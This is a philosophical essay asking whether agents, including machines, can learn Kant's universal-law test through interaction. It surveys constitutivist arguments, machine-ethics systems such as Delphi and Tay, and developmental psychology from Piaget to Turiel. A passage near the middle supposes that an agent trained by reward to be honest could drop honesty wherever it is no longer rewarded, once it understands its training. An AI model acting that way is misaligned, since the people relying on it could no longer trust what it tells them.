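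This seems to confuse the reason Albert can't deny a claim with the reason the claim is true. His being an agent may explain why he can't deny that Brenda should look after her food supply, but it doesn't explain why she should, since she would need to eat even if Albert had never been born. Beyleveld does distinguish a reason for believing something from the reason it is true, but he argues that an agent must treat the two as one where his own basic commitments are concerned. It is much less clear that Albert must do so with Brenda's.

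Beyleveld responds better to another of Korsgaard's criticisms. She objects that the duties Gewirth gives Albert concern Brenda but are owed to Albert himself. However, Brenda can release Albert from his duty by agreeing to the interference, which is fair evidence that he owes it to her.

Even if Gewirth's argument works, it gives Albert one principle about what agents need, not a procedure for testing new maxims. Taking office coffee without paying, for instance, hardly threatens anyone's ability to act. Albert could also work through the argument alone in a hut, because he only has to be able to think of other agents, not meet them.

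### Walden's society of interpreters

Other people matter far more in Walden's account, *Laws of nature, laws of freedom, and the social construction of normativity* (2012). He thinks that agents create agency together through their dealings with one another, and that being an agent requires following Kant's formula of the realm of ends. The realm of ends is an ideal community in which all rational beings live under laws that they make together. Of the philosophers discussed here, Walden comes closest to saying that universal principles arise from ordinary life among others.

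Walden starts with how people explain behaviour. If a can of paint falls on your head from a broken shelf, you find out why the shelf gave way. If a man hits you with the can, you explain it by his grudge and what he hoped to achieve. Walden calls this second kind of explanation interpretation. He regards it as a science of its own, like biology or economics, with laws that physics can't replace. On his view, someone is an agent to the extent that interpretation is the right way to explain what she does. So to be an agent, you must behave in ways that fit the laws of interpretation. Agency therefore comes in degrees, and Walden can allow that agents do wrong, because one act that makes no sense leaves you only a little less of an agent.

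He first tries to derive the universal-law test itself. Suppose, as Kant did, that we explain actions by maxims. Then a maxim explains an action only if a law connects them, which Walden writes as a claim about any person *x*, purpose *p* and action *φ*:

$$\forall x\,[(x\ \text{intends that}\ p\ \wedge\ x\ \text{chooses}\ \varphi\ \text{as a means to}\ p)\ \Box\!\!\rightarrow\ x\ \text{does}\ \varphi]$$

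The boxed arrow means "would", and covers situations that are not actual but are close to the actual one. Walden's example is MacDonald, who makes a false promise to get cash. In a world where many people did this, nobody would recognise such words as a promise, so MacDonald could choose to make a false promise there and fail. If that world is close enough to ours, no law connects his maxim with his action, so we can't explain the action by the maxim. We would have to say instead that greed had overwhelmed him.

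Walden abandons this version. He doubts that the world of universal lying is close enough to ours to matter. MacDonald could also add "but only if other people accept promises" to his maxim, and the law would then hold. Someone who plays tennis on Sunday mornings to avoid the crowds would fail, for the same reason as the passenger who likes the empty tram. Walden concludes that maxims are too narrow to explain what people do.

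His second version relies on the fact that the people who explain behaviour are also the people who produce it. He calls what follows the Mutual Interpretation Process:

1. Everyone acts, and together their actions make up the behaviour that needs explaining.
2. Each person tries to make sense of the behaviour she sees, using her own idea of how agents act.
3. If too much of it doesn't fit, she revises her idea.
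4. She checks what she is about to do against this idea and then acts, which gives everyone else something new to explain.
5. The process repeats, and with luck it settles at a point where nobody needs to revise anything.

In one of Walden's examples, a schoolgirl named Manfred waits outside a chemistry class dressed as a sailor, ready to sing to a classmate who has already turned her down. She realises that she would think anyone else doing this was crazy, and she gives up.

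Walden argues that this process is also a kind of lawmaking. When Tex rides a mechanical bull to impress a woman, he proposes bull-riding as a sensible way to court someone. Other people pass his law if they come to find such behaviour intelligible, and reject it if they behave in ways that make him look crazy. If everyone's actions and ideas of agency came to fit together perfectly, the result would be Kant's realm of ends. Thomas Hobbes thought people should submit to a similar negotiation because it serves their interests, but Walden thinks they take part in it simply by acting.

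### What the neighbours find intelligible

The process can produce very different standards. In P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels, people routinely lie to get out of engagements, but nobody could make sense of murder for money. In Personville, the gangster town in Dashiell Hammett's *Red Harvest*, everybody understands killing a man for pocket change, but lying to a loyal friend over something small is baffling. Walden accepts that each world's standards bind the people in it. A newcomer could learn to lie in Wodehouse's world or to kill in Personville through the same process.

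Walden answers that these worlds have reached only a local equilibrium, like a stick pinned by the current against a river bank. A wider and more systematic agreement would be more stable. He thinks that reasoning in ethics, as in science, requires more systematic explanations, and that this pushes people towards the realm of ends. He can therefore say that Rosa Parks was right to defy the standards of segregated Montgomery.

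But the universal part of the result then comes from reason's demand for system, and interaction supplies only the local part. Walden more or less accepts this, holding that every possible equilibrium must include the demand because agency depends on the power to reflect. Each of his agents therefore brings the most important part of universal principles to the interaction, rather than learning it from other people. A more systematic society is also not obviously a better one, since a caste society with a rule for every occasion might be very easy to interpret.

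Walden's reply to an objection about Lady Gaga, who once wore a dress made of meat, raises another problem. The objection is that her success at being baffling is hard to explain if agents have to be intelligible. Walden replies that we can understand her quite easily, since she may want fame or may be challenging artistic conventions. That seems right, but it makes intelligibility very easy to achieve. MacDonald's lie is also intelligible by this standard, since it is easier to understand than the dress. And understanding each other isn't enough for a realm of ends, where people's aims have to fit together. Two opposing generals may understand each other completely while having incompatible aims.

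Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, distinguishes two difficulties for Kantian views of this kind. One is that nobody can derive definite norms from agency. The other is that a picture of agents as separate individuals can't explain why morality is social. Samuel proposes a social conception of agency for the second difficulty but considers separate strategies for the first. The example of Personville suggests that treating them separately is wise, because its inhabitants are thoroughly social.

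### Agents who need nobody

The arguments differ most in what they imply about an agent so powerful that it has no need to cooperate. Hobbes gives such an agent little reason to accept universal principles, since his agents negotiate for their own benefit. O'Neill's explanation of the duty to help doesn't apply to it either, because it assumes the agent is vulnerable. Gewirth's fourth step supposes that Brenda can interfere with Albert, and if nobody could, he would have no use for a claim against her. Beyleveld's shorter argument avoids this difficulty because it relies on agency alone, but it has the weakness already described. Korsgaard's argument applies to the strong and the weak alike, since a powerful agent can understand the question "How would you like it?" as well as anyone. Hers would be the best answer to the problem of the powerful agent if reasons really were public.

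Walden says explicitly that the commitment doesn't depend on an agent's interests, so a strong agent can't escape it just by having nothing to gain. But nothing in his process gives participants equal influence. People influence it by acting, so someone who acts on a huge scale, or who can make others do as he likes, produces much of the behaviour that everyone else has to make sense of. A gang boss, for example, could make extortion the most intelligible way to act in his town. The process would be fairer among equals, whose cooperation the psychologist Jean Piaget thought so important for children, but Walden doesn't require equality.

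He also limits the norms of agency to human beings. Other rational creatures might have to live up to reason in some other way. All rational creatures share only more abstract norms, such as treating disagreement between perspectives as a reason to reconsider. A powerful creature of another kind could follow that norm carefully and still take what it wanted.

### Why be an agent?

David Enoch's objection would apply even if all these arguments succeeded. In *Agency, shmagency* (2006), he asks why anyone should care about being an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", who resembles an agent as closely as possible but lacks whatever constitutivists say is essential to agency. If Korsgaard told her that she isn't really acting unless she treats her maxims as laws, the shmagent could reply that she will do something very like acting instead. In *Shmagency Revisited* (2011), Enoch allows that the norms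 of agency could matter if we had an independent reason to be agents. Without one, he argues, they may be as arbitrary as the desires we happen to have.

Many constitutivists reply that nobody can escape agency, and that the shmagent is already doing what agents do when she asks for a reason. This reply works only against a shmagent who asks. It is also unclear why being unable to stop doing something should oblige you to do it properly, since a man who can't stop counting stairs has no duty to count them accurately.

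In *The Shmagency Question* (2015), Matthew Silverstein argues that both sides have misunderstood where agency's norm gets its authority. He thinks the question of what your reasons are makes sense only from an agent's point of view, so once we know what agency requires, no further question about reasons remains. In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* (2018), Paakkunainen denies that constitutivists need to find a reason to be an agent. The nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Similarly, you can have a reason to avoid burning your hand without having a reason to be a creature that feels pain.

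Paakkunainen seems right that Enoch asks for too much. But her reply defends only the norms that agency turns out to contain, and constitutivists face a trade-off over what agency means. If it means having purposes and taking steps towards them, hardly anybody can give it up, but very little follows from it. Much more may follow if agency means testing each desire by asking whether you could make acting on it a law, but then many capable creatures are not agents. Chai and Railton's robot vacuum cleaner gets around the room well without applying this test. A cleverer machine might also plan and bargain without applying it or detecting that anything was missing.

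### Having a commitment without knowing it

Even if one of these arguments is sound and every agent is committed to a universal principle, agents may not be aware of that commitment. People have many commitments they have never noticed. For example, anyone who accepts the ordinary rules of arithmetic is committed to a particular answer to 4,817 times 362, but hardly anyone knows what it is.

People can also know what they are committed to and not do it. Beyleveld says that even if I must accept that I ought to do something, or else misunderstand what I am, I can fail to do it and still be an agent. Korsgaard similarly says that reflection has authority over us but not irresistible power. We do things we have decided not to do, and then feel guilty.

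One of Korsgaard's examples shows how long a commitment might go unnoticed. A knight believes he will be dishonoured unless he fights a duel with a man who has insulted him. He is right that his reputation will otherwise suffer in his small social world. Korsgaard thinks that our present idea of moral wrongness, which concerns a person's relation to humanity as a whole, came only with the Enlightenment. If her argument is sound, the knight was already committed to valuing the humanity of the man he meant to kill. He could reflect carefully all his life by the standards around him and never discover this.

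So an agent could be committed to the universal-law test but lack all four things that it might learn: it might behave badly, know no universal rules, be unable to apply the test and see no reason to obey it. Calling the principle built in would be misleading, because the agent's mind might not yet contain anything that corresponds to it. Kant's term "original acquisition", for concepts that the mind produces when experience prompts it, accommodates such a case more easily.

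The agent would still have to discover its commitment. Gewirth's agent could do it alone, by thinking about what it needs. Korsgaard's tormentor discovers it when his victim speaks to him. Walden's account is closer to ordinary learning: a person keeps revising her idea of agency as she meets more people. He says a woman from present-day Brooklyn is unlikely to know much about how women in ancient India expressed grief, and may find some of it inexplicable only because she has seen so little of it. Knowing a wider range of people would help her understand them. It might also help her understand the people of Personville, without showing her what was wrong with how they lived.

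## Whether experience can teach a principle that claims necessity

Meeting more people can teach someone how people live, but Kant thought it could never teach her how anyone must live. He argued in the *Groundwork* that the moral law can't come from experience at all. If he is right, acting among others could at most prompt an agent to use the universal-law test.

### Kant's case against examples

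Kant's main argument is that a moral law holds with absolute necessity, which experience can't establish. In the preface, he says that "Thou shalt not lie" applies to all rational beings, not only humans. Experience can show that honest traders keep their customers in every town anyone has visited, but it can't show that every rational being ought to be honest, including beings nobody has met. Kant allows that a precept based on experience may be a practical rule, and even universal in some respects, but he won't call it a moral law, even if only its motive comes from experience.

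Kant also argues that we cannot learn the moral standard from examples, because we already need it to recognise that someone is good. He applies this even to Jesus, whom people must compare with their own ideal of moral perfection before they can call him holy. For Kant, examples serve only to prove that people can do what the law commands and to make a general rule easier to picture.

Kant also holds that the moral law does not depend on anyone having followed it. Everyone would owe their friends honesty even if no friend had ever been honest.

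The argument about recognising examples is weaker than the argument about necessity. A girl who can't yet recognise a heron can learn what herons are when her father points them out, and he can point out kind acts in the same way. Kant could reply that she has then learned which acts her father approves of, but not why. Critics of machine ethics now say much the same about computers trained on human verdicts.

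### Training a machine on human verdicts

Liwei Jiang and colleagues built a system called Delphi in 2021 to answer moral questions in ordinary English. They trained it on short descriptions of situations, many of them from the website Reddit, paired with people's judgments. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, assume that the training minimises something like

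$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(j_n \mid s_n)$$

where $s_n$ is a situation and $j_n$ is the judgment somebody gave of it. The sum gets smaller as Delphi gives a higher probability to what people actually said. Nothing in the formula depends on whether they were right. Even a perfectly trained Delphi would therefore only match a poll of the same people at the same time.

Delphi's answers also mix several kinds of "should". It gives negative verdicts on drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy and on drinking coffee if you are Mormon. The first is advice about health and the second reflects a religious rule. Both verdicts look like moral prohibitions, though a person who knows the reasons can tell the difference.

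In an earlier paper, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), the same critics compared this method with a contest to guess the weight of an ox. Francis Galton reported in 1907 that the average guess came very close. Talat, Blix and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality this way. An ox can be weighed to check the guess, but there is no such check on a moral verdict. They point out that in some parts of Europe most people hold hostile views about Roma, and averaging those views wouldn't make them correct.

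*Values, Ethics, Morals?* (2023), a survey of research on language and morality, finds that a whole group of systems mistakenly infer "ought" from "is" because they learn from descriptions of what people think and then issue verdicts of their own. A designer could make the inference valid by adding a premise that machines ought to reflect the values people display. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) rejects that premise because people often behave badly. Trainers can keep bad behaviour out of the data, but then the machine's norms rest on the trainers' own principles, which they still have to justify.

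This argument led Olson to write Kant's formula into his machine. Olson (2022) had made a related case in an earlier paper, *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*. He recalls Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was soon calling feminism a cancer. Microsoft withdrew it the day it was released. Olson says a system that learns norms only from other people depends on luck, because it gets morality right only if they do.

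Olson proposes testing for this by training a system on ordinary verdicts and then on the same verdicts reversed. Its verdicts about business suits should change, but its verdict that hitting people with a bat is wrong should not. A system that ignored new information about bats would pass this part of the test, so Olson also requires the system to trace its verdict back to a first principle. But he concedes that a principle written in by a designer may be just as empirical as a learned one, since the machine then accepts it on the designer's word. The objection therefore gives little reason to prefer hard-coding to learning.

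It also applies more clearly to arguments than to learning. If I argue that lying is wrong because most people say so, I commit the fallacy. A child who grows up thinking that lying is wrong may not have made that argument. Her upbringing caused the belief, and whether anything justifies it is a separate question.

### How we learn a sum and why it is true

Experience can teach someone a principle without being the evidence for it. If a boy learning to add puts five beads with seven and counts eleven, his teacher tells him to count again, and neither of them considers that the sum might have changed. The beads taught him the sum, but he doesn't treat them as evidence for it. If he did, he would also treat the count of eleven as evidence against it. Kant makes this distinction in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, where he says that all our knowledge begins with experience but doesn't all arise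 from it.

The *Groundwork* argument shows at most that experience can't justify a necessary law. Experience might still bring someone to understand one, so the argument doesn't show that nobody could learn the universal-law test.

The comparison helps less with justification. Once the boy understands that each number is one more than the last, he can start at seven, add one five times, and see without the beads that he must reach twelve. Someone who learned the universal-law test from her neighbours would need a similar argument to show that the test must hold. Constitutivists have tried to build one from the nature of agency, but their arguments have gaps. Until someone fills them, she cannot prove that the principle binds every rational being, as it is supposed to, and neither could someone born with it.

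### Acquired, but not from experience

Kant held that some of our most general concepts are neither innate nor learned from experience. In 1790 he answered Johann August Eberhard, who had claimed that the *Critique* contained little that Leibniz had not already said. Kant wrote that he admitted no innate concepts. He argued that people acquire even the concepts of cause and substance, but that they acquire them "originally". He borrowed the term from natural law, where you acquire something originally if nobody owned it before you. Likewise, the mind makes the concept of substance rather than getting it from the objects it meets.

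Vanzo's *Leibniz on Innate Ideas and Kant on the Origin of the Categories* reconstructs how this might work. Suppose I judge that the dog is wet and that the leaf is brown. My mind looks for regularities in everything, including its own judging, and notices that both judgments ascribe a property to a thing. It ignores the dog and the leaf and keeps the form of the judgment. This leaves the idea of something that has properties and isn't itself a property of anything else, which is Kant's concept of substance. I might never form the concept of gold if I never came across any, but any experience would give me material for the concept of substance, so people with very different lives end up with the same one.

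Kant still holds that the ground of these concepts, which makes them arise in this way and no other, is innate. Vanzo argues that the concepts are therefore innate in two ordinary senses, since we are disposed from birth to form them and their content comes from the mind. He reads Kant's attacks on innate concepts as aimed at Crusius, who thought God had planted them in us. *Epigenesis of Pure Reason* discusses how Kant compared the two views with rival theories of the embryo, one in which the organism is already formed at the start and only grows, and another in which it takes shape as it develops.

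Vanzo seems right that original acquisition is closer to innateness than Kant's denial suggests. But original acquisition doesn't mean that the concept is present before experience. The concept also isn't learned in the sense that matters here, because the person would have it even with a different upbringing.

### Does the moral law arise this way?

Kant's reply to Eberhard concerns concepts we use to know objects. Vanzo lists virtue among the concepts that Kant regards as given a priori, so the account probably covers some moral concepts too. Kant goes further in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where he says that we become conscious of the moral law as soon as we draw up maxims for ourselves. He says we become conscious of it in the same way that we become aware of theoretical principles, by attending to the necessity with which reason prescribes them.

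This looks very much like original acquisition. An agent would need wants and plans, and perhaps people it could lie to, before it formed any maxims. Once it had formed them, it could notice a demand in its own reasoning that other people had not put there, and almost any life among others would give it occasion to do so.

An agent could form the idea of a universal law without being bound by one, just as people can form the idea of fate without being subject to it. Kant gives a separate argument that we are entitled to use the concepts of cause and substance, but he says no such argument is available for the moral law. Instead he calls our consciousness of that law a "fact of reason", which we can't derive from anything we knew before and which forces itself on us.

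Kant illustrates this with a man whose prince threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an honourable person. The man may not dare to say what he would do, but Kant thinks he will admit at once that he could refuse, because he knows that he ought to.

Many people would probably answer as Kant expects. What their answer shows is less clear, since a man brought up on stories of martyrs would give it too. Philippa Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), suspected that talk of morality's binding force may mean little more than that we feel unable to escape it. Strict teaching can produce that feeling about many things, including which foods to eat. Kant would deny that the fact of reason is a feeling. Still, the man would judge that he ought to refuse whether the judgment came from his reason or his upbringing.

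Kant's remarks on education raise the same difficulty. He suggests telling a ten-year-old boy about a man under pressure from powerful people to help slander an innocent woman, such as Anne Boleyn. They offer him gifts and high rank, and he refuses. Then his friends threaten to drop him, his relatives to disinherit him, and the king to take his freedom and his life. His family begs him to give in. Kant expects the boy to approve of the man, then admire him, and finally wish to be like him.

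The story is supposed to bring out a standard that the boy already has. Kant accordingly warns teachers in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) not to tell a naughty pupil to copy a well-behaved one, because that would only make him hate the other pupil. He wants the pupil to compare himself with what a human being ought to be. But the teacher chose the story, and the boy had already heard ten years of other stories. A boy from Personville might think the man a fool. If Kant is right, patient questioning should change that boy's mind without giving him a new standard, though it would be hard to keep the questions from suggesting one.

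### The tortoise and the pupil

Another argument for building something in applies to every kind of learning. In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), a tortoise accepts two premises, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing. It won't conclude that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion is true. The tortoise agrees, but still won't draw the conclusion. Achilles can keep adding premises forever without success, because the tortoise lacks the ability to move from premises to a conclusion.

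Wittgenstein describes a similar trouble with examples. A teacher shows a pupil how to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8, and he continues it correctly up to 1,000. Then he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, he says he was going on in the same way. The examples she gave him were all below 1,000 and fit his rule as well as hers. She could give him a rule for interpreting the examples, but he could misapply that rule too. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of following a rule that doesn't consist in interpreting it.

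So a learner can't get all its rules from instruction and examples. It must already tend to generalize in some ways rather than others, a tendency called inductive bias in machine learning. Suppose a machine describes acts by three yes-or-no features: whether the act deceives someone, whether it injures someone, and whether it would still work if everyone did it. That gives eight kinds of act, and $2^8 = 256$ possible rules about which to forbid. After verdicts on six kinds, $2^2 = 4$ rules still fit. For each of the two remaining kinds, two of those rules forbid it and two permit it. Without a prior bias toward some rules over others, the machine has no basis for predicting either verdict.

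This argument proves that something must be built in, but not that the universal-law test must be. It applies equally to chess and tram timetables, which nobody thinks are innate. A built-in preference for simple rules would be enough for Wittgenstein's pupil to continue the series correctly. Whether it would be enough for morality depends on how much information the learner's experience contains, which is the issue in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments for an innate moral grammar.

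Following any rule already means treating like cases alike, so every learner starts with some universality, as a defender of Kant might point out. But this is only Hare's kind of universality, which Albert the egoist already has.

The tortoise's problem also arises for the last of the four things an agent might learn, accepting the test as binding. The coffee drinker who can apply the test could come to believe "I ought to follow the test" and still take the coffee. Simon Blackburn makes a similar point in *Practical Tortoise Raising* (1995), arguing that no further fact or reasoning can by itself guarantee that someone acts. Accepting the test must therefore include a disposition to act on it. This doesn't show that the disposition is innate, because people often acquire dispositions through practice.

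### What ordinary learning can do

Naturalists, who study moral thought as a part of nature, often think Kant and his followers underrate experience. Railton argues in *Moral Learning* (2017) that a child can learn a great deal about morality with general learning abilities. A navigating animal builds a map centred on itself and another that shows the layout from no particular position. It combines these maps with what it has learned about risk and reward. Railton cites evidence that infants do something similar with people, forming expectations about who is helpful based on more than how each person treats them. He thinks children can build on this by working out causes and imagining what others feel, with no innate moral faculty.

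Such a child can also disagree with the people who brought her up, because she can tell that an insult hurts and so has evidence of her own. Delphi had only people's verdicts to learn from, so if all those people had approved of mistreating Roma, it would have had little basis for reaching a different verdict.

Railton's account therefore answers the "is" and "ought" objection much better than averaging opinions does, but it doesn't yet produce the universal-law test. From a map of everybody's gains and losses, the office coffee drinker can learn that one free cup costs her colleagues almost nothing. She could use the same abilities to imagine everyone taking free coffee and see that the tin would run out. But the map doesn't explain why that imagined result should count against taking a cup in the real office.

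Railton also makes a weaker claim for morality than Kant does. In *Moral Realism* (1986) he says that a person may be morally obliged to be more generous even if generosity would serve none of his aims, and he accepts that such a person may have no reason to comply. If moral principles need not give every rational being a reason to comply, Kant's main objection to learning them from experience loses most of its force. But then a powerful agent who doesn't care about other people may be acting wrongly without making any mistake in reasoning, which Kant wanted to rule out.

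### A principle that paid

Suppose an agent learns to test its maxims because agents who did so got more of what they wanted. If it later finds this out, it could lose confidence in the principle, just as Korsgaard's lawyer lost confidence in her disgust at injustice.

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), Richard Joyce thinks that natural selection gave us moral beliefs because they were useful, whether or not they were true. To show why this matters, he imagines one pill that makes you believe Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo and another that makes you believe he lost. If you learn that your belief came from a pill, you should stop relying on it until you find some evidence, even though it may be true. Rewards during an agent's own lifetime could have the same effect as natural selection. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik mention the complaint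 that an agent trained by reward can justify its choices only by saying that they maximised the reward. They also distinguish doing the right thing from getting it right. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders to look good does the right thing, but getting it right means giving because people are dying.

Usefulness doesn't always discredit a belief. Shepherds who count correctly lose fewer sheep, and we can't explain why without mentioning how many sheep there were, so the usefulness of counting depends on its being correct. But we can explain why honesty is useful by saying that people stop dealing with cheats, and this explanation doesn't require cheating to be wrong.

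Even if the worry is justified, the agent can keep its knowledge of which maxims would defeat themselves if everyone acted on them. False promises, for example, would stop working if everyone made them, however the agent learned this, and it can check this again. But it may have to give up the conviction that it must not act on such maxims.

Building the principle in would not remove the worry. In the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787), Kant considers the idea that God planted the concept of cause in us and made it fit the world. He objects that we could then say only that we are made in a way that keeps us from thinking otherwise, which is exactly what a sceptic wants. The same objection applies to a moral principle built in by evolution or a programmer. An agent that discovered where the principle came from would have as much reason to doubt it as an agent that had learned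 it from rewards.

Kant thought that even people who have the right principle easily talk themselves out of it. When they want something, they question their duties and adjust them to their wishes. He recommended philosophy to make the principle last, rather than to teach a new one. An agent that had learned honesty from rewards would be most at risk of abandoning it once it understood its own training. It could then drop honesty wherever it was no longer rewarded, unless it had already found another reason to be honest.

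## Learning rules through cooperation with equals in childhood

A child who tells the truth only because her parents punish lies has no reason to go on once the punishments stop. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), argued that children find a better reason by playing with each other. Unlike adults, playmates of the same age can't impose rules, so they have to settle on ones that everyone in the game is willing to keep. Psychologists have tested and debated this idea for nearly a century.

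### The game of marbles

Piaget and his colleagues gave marbles to boys in Geneva and Neuchâtel and claimed to have forgotten how to play. Once a boy had explained the game, they asked him to invent a new rule and say whether it would be fair to use it. They also asked who had made the rules and whether people had always played that way.

Younger boys thought the rules had always existed and came from their fathers, the town authorities or God. A ten-year-old called Ben made up a rule that he said all his friends would like, but he thought playing by it would be cheating because he had invented it. Boys of eleven or twelve thought that children had made the rules and could change them if the other players agreed, and they usually kept to them. The youngest boys played however they liked and could all win at once, even though they thought the rules were sacred.

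Piaget explained this with two kinds of respect. A small child respects adults without expecting the same in return, so whatever they command becomes a duty. He called this heteronomy, or living under someone else's law. Playmates respect each other, and their cooperation leads to autonomy, in which the child regards the rules as partly his own. Children's reasons for not lying change in a similar way. They first think a lie is wrong because adults punish it, later that it is wrong in itself, and finally that it is wrong because people who lie to each other can't trust each other.

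Boys in Neuchâtel stopped playing marbles at about fourteen, so a boy of twelve or thirteen had no older players to tell him what to do. Piaget thought these boys would have become independent later than they did if men had played marbles too.

Agreeing on rules for marbles falls far short of Kant's test. Piaget comes closest to the test when he discusses revenge. Children first think it fair to return exactly the blows they receive. Some later prefer forgiveness, and one ten-year-old boy explained that there is no end to revenge. Piaget concluded that these children were looking for conduct that people could keep returning to each other indefinitely. The boy had noticed something about revenge as a general practice, not just about whether two blows were equal. But he may have noticed it just by watching a fight drag on, which doesn't require imagining everyone in the world taking revenge.

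Piaget denied that rules are innate, since children get them from older people. But he thought that sympathy and pity come from within the child, and that reciprocity later draws on such feelings.

The interviews can't show that playing with equals caused the change. Twelve-year-old boys had played more marbles than six-year-olds, but they had also gone through six more years of school, family quarrels and growing up.

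### How playmates become "anyone"

A boy who has learned to deal fairly with his playmates may not have learned to deal fairly with anyone else. The American philosopher George Herbert Mead tried to explain how children generalise from particular partners to other people. In *Mind, Self, and Society* (1934), which his students compiled after his death, he compares a small child's play with an organised game. A small child at play takes one role at a time, such as a shopkeeper and then a policeman. But to know where to throw the ball in baseball, a child must have some idea of what every other player will do and what they all expect of her. She gets this by learning the positions, which anybody might fill.

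Mead called this organised set of expectations the "generalised other". A child who has it can look at her own conduct as her team or town would, without thinking of anyone in particular. Mead connected the idea directly to Kant. He thought moral judgments are universal because when we make them we take the attitude of the whole community, and ultimately of all rational beings.

The last step, to the attitude of all rational beings, is much bigger than the others. A baseball player learns what first basemen expect because they complain when she gets it wrong, but she never hears from all rational beings. Mead knew that communities can be wrong, and said that someone who defies hers appeals to a larger and better community that would outvote it. This describes reformers well, but it doesn't explain where they get their idea of the better community. A girl in Personville could take the attitude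 of her whole town and come to expect murder for small sums of money.

The generalised other also shows her what people expect, whereas Kant asks what would happen if everyone did as she does. She could know that her colleagues expect her to pay into the coffee tin without wondering what would happen if nobody did.

### Kohlberg and the missing sixth stage

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended Piaget's work into adulthood. In his best-known story, a man called Heinz has a wife who is dying of cancer. A druggist has a medicine that might save her but charges ten times what it costs him to make, and Heinz can raise only half the price. Kohlberg asked people whether Heinz should steal the drug, and why. He sorted their reasons into six stages:

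1. avoiding punishment and obeying those in power;
2. serving one's own interests and trading favours;
3. being a good person in the eyes of family and friends;
4. upholding the law and the social order;
5. respecting basic rights and laws that people could agree to;
6. following universal principles that one has chosen for oneself.

He thought everyone goes through the stages in this order, though most people stop before the last one. Chances to see things from someone else's point of view help people advance, and friends are only one source of those chances.

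Kohlberg placed universal moral reasoning at Stage 6 and called its method moral musical chairs. You imagine yourself in each person's place in turn and ask which claims you could still make if you didn't know which place would be yours. In his dilemma about a husband who considers stealing a drug for his dying wife, the druggist can't insist on his price if he might turn out to be the wife, but she can insist on her life even if she might turn out to be the druggist. This is close in spirit to Kant, but it differs from the universal-law test because it swaps the people in one situation and doesn't require imagining a world in which every husband steals.

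Interviewers recorded what people said, and scorers matched their reasons to examples in a manual. Someone who said Heinz should steal could get the same score as someone who said he shouldn't. Kohlberg had placed some teenagers at stage 6 under an early version of the scoring, but they scored lower under the stricter manual. When he and his colleagues applied it to 58 American boys they had followed for twenty years, none reached stage 6, even as men. They left the stage out of the manual for lack of cases. In 1983 Kohlberg, Charles Levine and Alexandra Hewer wrote that their description of stage 6 had come from the writings of a few unusual people, such as Martin Luther King, who had formal training in philosophy and a commitment to moral leadership.

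Kohlberg's method could easily miss people who use the universal-law test without being able to explain it, so universal reasoning may not need the philosophical training that would put it out of most children's reach. Kant thought nearly everyone used the test this way. For example, a woman who puts her coin in the tin and says "Well, what if nobody did?" has given a good reason, but it is too short to be scored at stage 6. Kohlberg was also looking for people who organise all their moral thinking around one principle, while most people might universalise only now and then. Experiments with simpler questions have since found signs of universal reasoning in children as young as four.

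Forbes, Kaufman and Killen (2024), in *Development of Moral Cognition*, report that critics have faulted Piaget and Kohlberg for underestimating very young children and testing narrow groups of people. Both problems make the ages and order of the stages doubtful, but they don't refute the idea that children learn from their equals.

### Does it have to be another child?

Ann Cale Kruger tested Piaget's idea more directly in 1992. She had girls of about eight discuss moral dilemmas with either another girl of the same age or their mothers, and compared their reasoning before and afterwards. The girls who had talked to another girl did better. During the discussion, they had also more often picked up their partner's reasons and criticised or extended them. The girls who talked to their mothers were more likely to follow along.

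This is some of the best evidence for Piaget, but it comes from girls who had brief discussions, and it measures how well they talked about dilemmas afterwards. It also can't show that mothers are bad for moral reasoning. In a study reported in 1991, Lawrence Walker and John Taylor recorded conversations in 63 families and tested the children again two years later. Children advanced most if their parents asked for their opinions, checked that they had understood them and offered somewhat more advanced reasons. They advanced least if their parents lectured. Parents who listen may differ in many other ways from parents who lecture, so the style of conversation may not be the cause.

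Piaget wrote that adults can help a child's intellectual growth if they discuss things with the child "on an equal footing", though he thought they seldom did. He suggested studying the average parent on Sunday evening trains, where he had noticed parents giving many contradictory orders and waiting to catch their children doing wrong.

The important factor, then, seems to be that someone treats the child's reasons as worth answering. In *The Development of Language and Morality as Forms of Social Action*, Li (2022) separated two parts of such a conversation. Children aged four to five and a half decided how to divide things between two characters and discussed each decision with a puppet. The puppet either agreed or disagreed, and either asked for reasons or didn't. Both disagreement and requests for reasons encouraged fair decisions. Because Li controlled what the puppet said, this is better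 evidence of cause than the family recordings. But Li also decided beforehand which divisions counted as fair. A child could have learned that this puppet wanted a different answer, just as she might with a parent.

Another of Li's experiments shows that children need little negotiation before accepting a rule. Three-and-a-half-year-olds helped set up a tea party with either a woman or a six-year-old girl. They copied her choice of plates and cups more often when she said that people at Duke always used that kind than when she said she felt like using it. The rule was arbitrary, and nobody had agreed to it. Young children seem ready to treat "we always do this" as binding, which helps them learn local customs but not tell good customs from bad ones.

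### Hitting, pyjamas and chalk

The American psychologist Elliot Turiel found that small children don't think adults can cancel every rule, which suggests they don't see all rules as adult commands. In a study he published with Donna Weston in 1980, children from five upwards heard about one school that let pupils hit each other and another that let them take their clothes off. Most accepted that a school could allow undressing but thought it wrong for a school to allow hitting. Turiel called rules like the one against undressing conventional and rules like the one against hitting moral. Later studies found the same distinction in children of three and four.

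These children don't need years of playing marbles to see that some rules bind regardless of authority. Turiel thought they learned this from experience, but in a simpler way than Piaget supposed. A child who gets hit, or sees someone else cry, can tell what is wrong with hitting without negotiating with other children. Her rule against hitting is universal in one sense, because she applies it to other schools as well as her own, but she could have it without being able to test whether a new maxim could be a universal law.

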